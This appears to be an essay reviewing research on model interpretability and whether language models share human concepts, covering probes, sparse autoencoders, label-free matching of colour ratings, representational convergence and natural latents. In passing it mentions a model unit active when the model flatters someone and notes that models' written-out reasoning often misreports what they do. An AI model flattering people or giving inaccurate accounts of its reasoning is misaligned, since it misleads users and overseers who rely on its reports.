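If researchers could find out what "harmful" corresponds to inside a model, they might be able to predict its answers in cases that no test included. Davidson's interpreter couldn't look inside the speaker, but in 1974 David Lewis imagined one who could. This interpreter would try to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the facts about Karl as a physical system. Lewis admitted that nobody could do this with a real person.

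The exercise is more practical with a language model, because researchers can inspect and change every number in the network. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers proposes working out a model's beliefs and goals from its computations and relevant facts about its surroundings. Like his notion of quasi-beliefs, this proposal leaves open whether models have minds.

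### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Understanding what a model is thinking requires identifying the propositions it represents and its attitude to each, as well as its active concepts. If its concepts of killing and of humans are both active, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents "the patient has not consented", it might believe this, be supposing it for the sake of argument, or be trying to bring it about. Chalmers therefore suggests a long-term goal he calls thought logging, which is to keep a running record of a system's most important beliefs and goals. The log of a chess program might show that it wants to win, is 80% confident that a certain queen move would win, and so aims to make that move.

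Chalmers reviewed four methods in early 2025, and none came close to this. One is causal tracing, in which researchers scramble a model's activity for "The Eiffel Tower" and then restore parts to see which ones bring back the answer "Paris". They can then edit those parts so that the model says "Rome". An edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which looks like a change of belief, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

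Probes, like those that recovered the Othello board, can detect whether a model represents a given proposition as true. Researchers usually have to train a separate probe for each proposition, and must already know when it is true. In a small invented world, Feng and colleagues instead combined a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that detects which name goes with which country. They could then read off that Greg lives in Italy, for example, without training a probe for that fact.

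The pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge came from a third method, the sparse autoencoder. This is an extra network that redescribes a model's activity using a large number of units, few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will have one readable meaning. The largest one Anthropic used had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. The unit for the bridge can also respond to other bridges. Another unit is active when the model flatters someone, but this may not show that the model has the concept of flattery, since a person can flatter without having it.

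The last method is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This reasoning is already in sentences, but it is often an inaccurate or incomplete account of what the model is doing. It also can't settle what a model means by "harm", because the reasoning uses that word too.

Another drawback of using probes to compare concepts is that people supply the categories. A probe for harm finds whatever best separates the texts people labelled harmful from the rest, even if the model groups the texts differently.

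### Matching without labels

Another approach compares how the model and people arrange a whole set of items. It needs no labels until the end:

1. Ask people how different each pair of items is, for example each pair of colours, and put the answers in a table.
2. Make a second table for the model, using either its own ratings or the distances between its vectors.
3. Remove the names of the items from both tables.
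4. Look for the way of pairing items across the tables that best preserves the distances.
5. Restore the names and count how many items were paired with themselves.

A standard method for the fourth step minimises a quantity called the Gromov-Wasserstein distance:

GWD = min over Γ of Σᵢⱼₖₗ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j for people, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between items k and l for the model. The table Γ records the matching, where Γᵢₖ is how strongly item i is matched to item k. If i is matched to k and j to l, the formula adds a penalty when i and j are not as far apart as k and l. The best matching has the smallest total penalty. Each item's matching strengths must add up to a fixed total, so the method can't bring the penalty to zero by matching nothing.

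Three colours are enough to show when this works. Suppose that people and a model both put red and orange 2 apart, and both of those 5 from blue. Swapping red and orange then changes none of the distances, so the swap can't be detected from the tables. Now suppose that both put red 6 from blue instead, with the other distances unchanged. The table gives the total penalty for each matching, counting each pair of colours once.

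| Matching | Distances 2, 5, 5 | Distances 2, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Every colour with itself | 0 | 0 |
| Red and orange swapped | 0 | 2 |
| Red and blue swapped | 18 | 18 |
| Orange and blue swapped | 18 | 32 |
| All three moved round, in either direction | 18 | 26 |

With distances of 2, 5 and 6, only the correct matching has no penalty, but the penalty for swapping red and orange is small. If the model's distances had been 5 from red to blue and 6 from orange to blue, the method would have found a perfect match with red and orange swapped. Small differences in distance can therefore produce wrong pairings, even with a perfect score.

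### Ninety-three colours

Colour is a natural test because a model trained only on text has never seen any. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison between how such models arrange colour words and how people perceive colours. They thought a complete match unlikely because people's use of colour words depends on much besides perception. For instance, people call wine "white" when it is yellow.

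*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023) applied label-free matching to 93 colours. 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness looked at pairs of colours and rated the difference from 0 to 7. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from hex codes, which specify a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue. The researchers also included two standard formulas for colour difference, RGB and LAB, to check whether the models were merely doing a similar calculation. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to match one set of 93 colours to another, so they ran the search 500 times from random starting points and kept the best result.

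| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation of distances | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

The LAB formula correlates with people's ratings nearly as well as GPT-4 does, yet it places almost no colours correctly. Guessing would place about 1% correctly. A correlation can therefore be high when the broad layout is right, with all the reds far from all the greens, even if the finer arrangement differs.

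GPT-4's result is impressive, but it is based only on the model's answers about colours, because Kawakita and colleagues could not examine its internal vectors. The instructions also mentioned how people describe colours, and GPT-4's training data presumably included a good deal about which colours people find similar. GPT-4 could therefore predict people's ratings well even if colours were arranged differently in its internal vectors.

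The method is limited because two speakers can refer to the same colours without having matching structures. People with red–green colour blindness refer to red when they say "red", as people with typical colour vision do, although the colour-blind group's arrangement of colours hardly matched the typical one.

Later studies extended such comparisons beyond colour. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, by Akhil Ramidi and Kevin Scharp, reviews many of them. Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements in which people, ChatGPT-3.5 and an early Gemini model picked the odd one out of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854. Sixty-six dimensions could summarise each group's judgements, and most of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as whether an object is related to animals. The models arranged the objects much as people did, and their arrangements also resembled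 patterns of activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

Schnaus and colleagues matched the internal vectors of vision models to those of language models without any paired examples. With ten categories, they could check every possible matching and sometimes got all ten right. A faster method that also works on larger problems correctly identified 51% of the pictures in a standard ten-category collection, where guessing would get 10%.

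Some of the evidence in the review is weaker. He and colleagues compared word vectors with electrical activity in the brains of people listening to stories. The better of two models had an average correlation of about 0.09, which leaves nearly all of the variation unexplained.

### Whether models converge

If networks trained differently arranged their representations in the same way, that would be some evidence that they were picking up something real. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whether they learn from text, pictures or something else. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things.

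The evidence is good for models that process text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system called vec2vec to translate one model's document vectors into another's, without telling it which vectors belonged to the same document. For two pairs of models, the translated vector was closest to the right document's vector 99% and 95% of the time. A simpler matching method almost always failed on both pairs, although on one pair its translations had an average cosine of 0.85 with the correct vectors. As with the LAB formula, a high average similarity did not mean that the items matched.

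These models had all learned from human writing, so a shared structure might come from the writing. Pictures and text provide a harder test. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest to it, and compared them with the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption. The score for each item is

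shared neighbours / 10,

and the researchers averaged this over all the items. More capable language models tended to score higher.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that this test was too easy. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may include anything with wheels, because nothing closer is available. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the average score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, still far above chance but less than one shared neighbour in a hundred. The vision model might now match a car with others in the same pose, while the language model matched its caption with others about the same make. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections, so high scores were still possible on the stricter test. Longer captions helped only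 up to about 250 words.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Similarly, a model and a person could both place "consent" near "permission" and still differ on whether ticking a box counts as consent.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) raises two statistical problems. Some measures of similarity go up when networks have more dimensions, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. The correlation between a language model's ability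 and its overall similarity to vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure. It stayed near 0.85 when they measured similarity by shared neighbours instead.

They also found that models matched in which items were neighbours but not in the distances between them. This may be a problem for label-free matching, because the Gromov-Wasserstein formula compares distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result at a larger scale in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. They linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of connections, and found that more capable models shared more of the same links. This trend weakened as they required the lengths of the links to match more closely.

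In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argued that these studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strictness. They found that about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared in the kind of network You and colleagues used joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the network result mostly repeats the finding about neighbours. They also traced some of the loss of overall convergence to the way Gröger and colleagues corrected the best score across layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, more capable language models still tended to be more similar to vision models. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangements converge.

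Networks can also be similar because of how people build them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 for similarity to each other, while trained ones scored 0.612. The paper concludes that training makes models less alike, and that the remaining similarity reflects shared design and data. The drop is hard to interpret because Gröger and colleagues found that this kind of score can be high for unrelated networks, but the result shows that a score of 0.6 means little without a comparison.

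*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds the case for convergence overwhelming but accepts that there is no agreement about what models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* objects that convergence doesn't by itself show what a state represents, since networks may have learned the same spurious correlation. Two wolf classifiers, for example, could agree perfectly while both detected snow instead of wolves.

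Ramidi and Scharp think independently trained systems share an underlying geometry, but they reject the idea that it must reflect fundamental reality. All of the data come from humans living on Earth, so the shared structure might come from human brains or surroundings instead. This is a good objection to the Platonic hypothesis, but much less of a problem for the claim that models share our concepts, because a structure that came from people would be a reason to expect models to resemble people.

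### From matching to reference

Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning the word vectors of two languages without any translated examples. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) uses this result to argue that the words models use refer to things. He argues that the alignment would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to other words, so they must have learned something about what words refer to.

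His first premise is doubtful. If "dog" relates to other English words much as "Hund" relates to other German words, those relations could be enough to align the two. Piantadosi and Hill explain the same evidence this way.

Søgaard's better evidence is that simple mappings can also connect a model's vectors to images and to recordings of brain activity. He calls this weak reference because it connects words to other representations of the world, while strong reference would connect them to the world itself. But weak reference faces the same objection as Harnad's stored images of horses, because something still has to make those other representations about the world.

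Even if a model's colour words match people's colours in only one way, the match does not show that the words are about colours. Suppose the distances between "red", "orange" and "blue" in a model are 2, 5 and 6, and this gives a unique match with people's colours. Three towns that are 2, 5 and 6 kilometres apart would also match the words in only one way. The distances determine which colour or which town would go with each word, but they don't determine whether the words are about colours or towns.

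In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman made a more general objection. If we can choose any relations among a set of things, we can give the set any structure we want, provided it has the right number of members. Søgaard replies that a language model's relations aren't arbitrary, because the cosine fixes how far apart its words are, and people recognise many of the relations, such as one thing being a kind of another. This seems right as far as it goes. The objection from the towns also becomes less serious as the number of items grows. Ninety-three colours have 4,278 distances between them, and 93 towns would be very unlikely to have the same ones.

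But some alternatives don't depend on coincidence. Water and its counterpart on Twin Earth have the same relations to everything around them, however many items we include. The permutation argument also uses relations that copy the ordinary ones exactly, though someone who accepts natural properties can reject them as contrived. A match in structure therefore can't by itself determine which of two identical structures a word belongs to.

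One such requirement, which Søgaard takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, is that the system's use of the match must explain its success, as in Williams's argument about historical dates. As evidence that language models meet it, Søgaard cites studies in which models did better at other tasks when they were structurally more similar to each other across languages, or to databases of facts. This is suggestive, but better training could improve both the match and the performance without one explaining the other. A more direct test would be to edit the vectors to spoil the match and see whether performance fell.

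Søgaard eventually accepts that external causes also contribute to reference. He thinks structure might fix what colour words refer to, while chains of communication more naturally fix what names refer to. He doesn't think external causes are enough by themselves, because a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal connection to its training text as a good model.

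### Natural latents

The studies of convergence test whether different systems have similar concepts, while Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when systems must have them. They start from the problem that two systems can make the same predictions while using quite different concepts internally. In practice, this seems to happen less often than it could. Children can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out most of the things a word is likely to mean.

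They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each uses some hidden quantity, or latent, to explain how the two parts are connected. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once someone knows Λ, learning about one part reveals nothing more about the other.
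- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, with no uncertainty left.

Temperature is their standard example. When a gas in a sealed container has settled down, measuring either of two well-separated regions gives very nearly the temperature of both, so the temperature is redundant. It also mediates between the regions, because once we know it, knowing the exact positions of the molecules in one region gives us practically no information about those in the other.

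Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's also mediates between the two parts, then Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's. Roughly, anything Alice could learn from either part alone is information the parts share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain that information. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other, and the two concepts are equivalent.

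The converse also holds. Bob is allowed to use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, X₂ adds no information about X₁. For the guarantee to cover this choice, Alice must be able to work out her latent from X₁ alone. The same reasoning applies to X₂, so any latent with the guarantee must satisfy the redundancy condition.

The result holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most of the flips were heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so seeing it leaves an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Wentworth and Lorell show that someone who thinks in terms of the coin's exact bias can therefore work out the majority with at most about 0.12 bits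 of uncertainty. The translation works in only one direction, since the exact bias can't be worked out from knowing that most flips were heads.

This guarantees translatability, which neither Davidson's argument nor the studies of convergence do. But it doesn't guarantee a shared concept. If Bob's latent is a photograph of X₁, then Alice's latent can be calculated from it, but Bob may still have no concept that corresponds to hers.

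Nobody knows how many of our concepts meet the conditions. Natural latents don't always exist, and Wentworth and Lorell didn't look for any in a language model. Their theorem also requires the two agents to make the same predictions about the parts of the world in question, which a model and a person may not do.

Whether a concept qualifies also depends on which observations we choose. Suppose X₁ is a patient's consent form and X₂ is a video of the operation. The form may show whether the patient consented, but the operation looks the same either way, so consent is not redundant. A recording of the patient's conversation with the surgeon would be a better choice for X₂. If the form and the recording agree about consent in 999 of 1,000 cases, patients consent about half the time, and the mediation condition holds, the theorem allows only about 0.02 bits of uncertainty in translating the concept.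 But this is an average over all cases, and the uncertainty could be concentrated in the few where the patient signed the form but said no to the surgeon.
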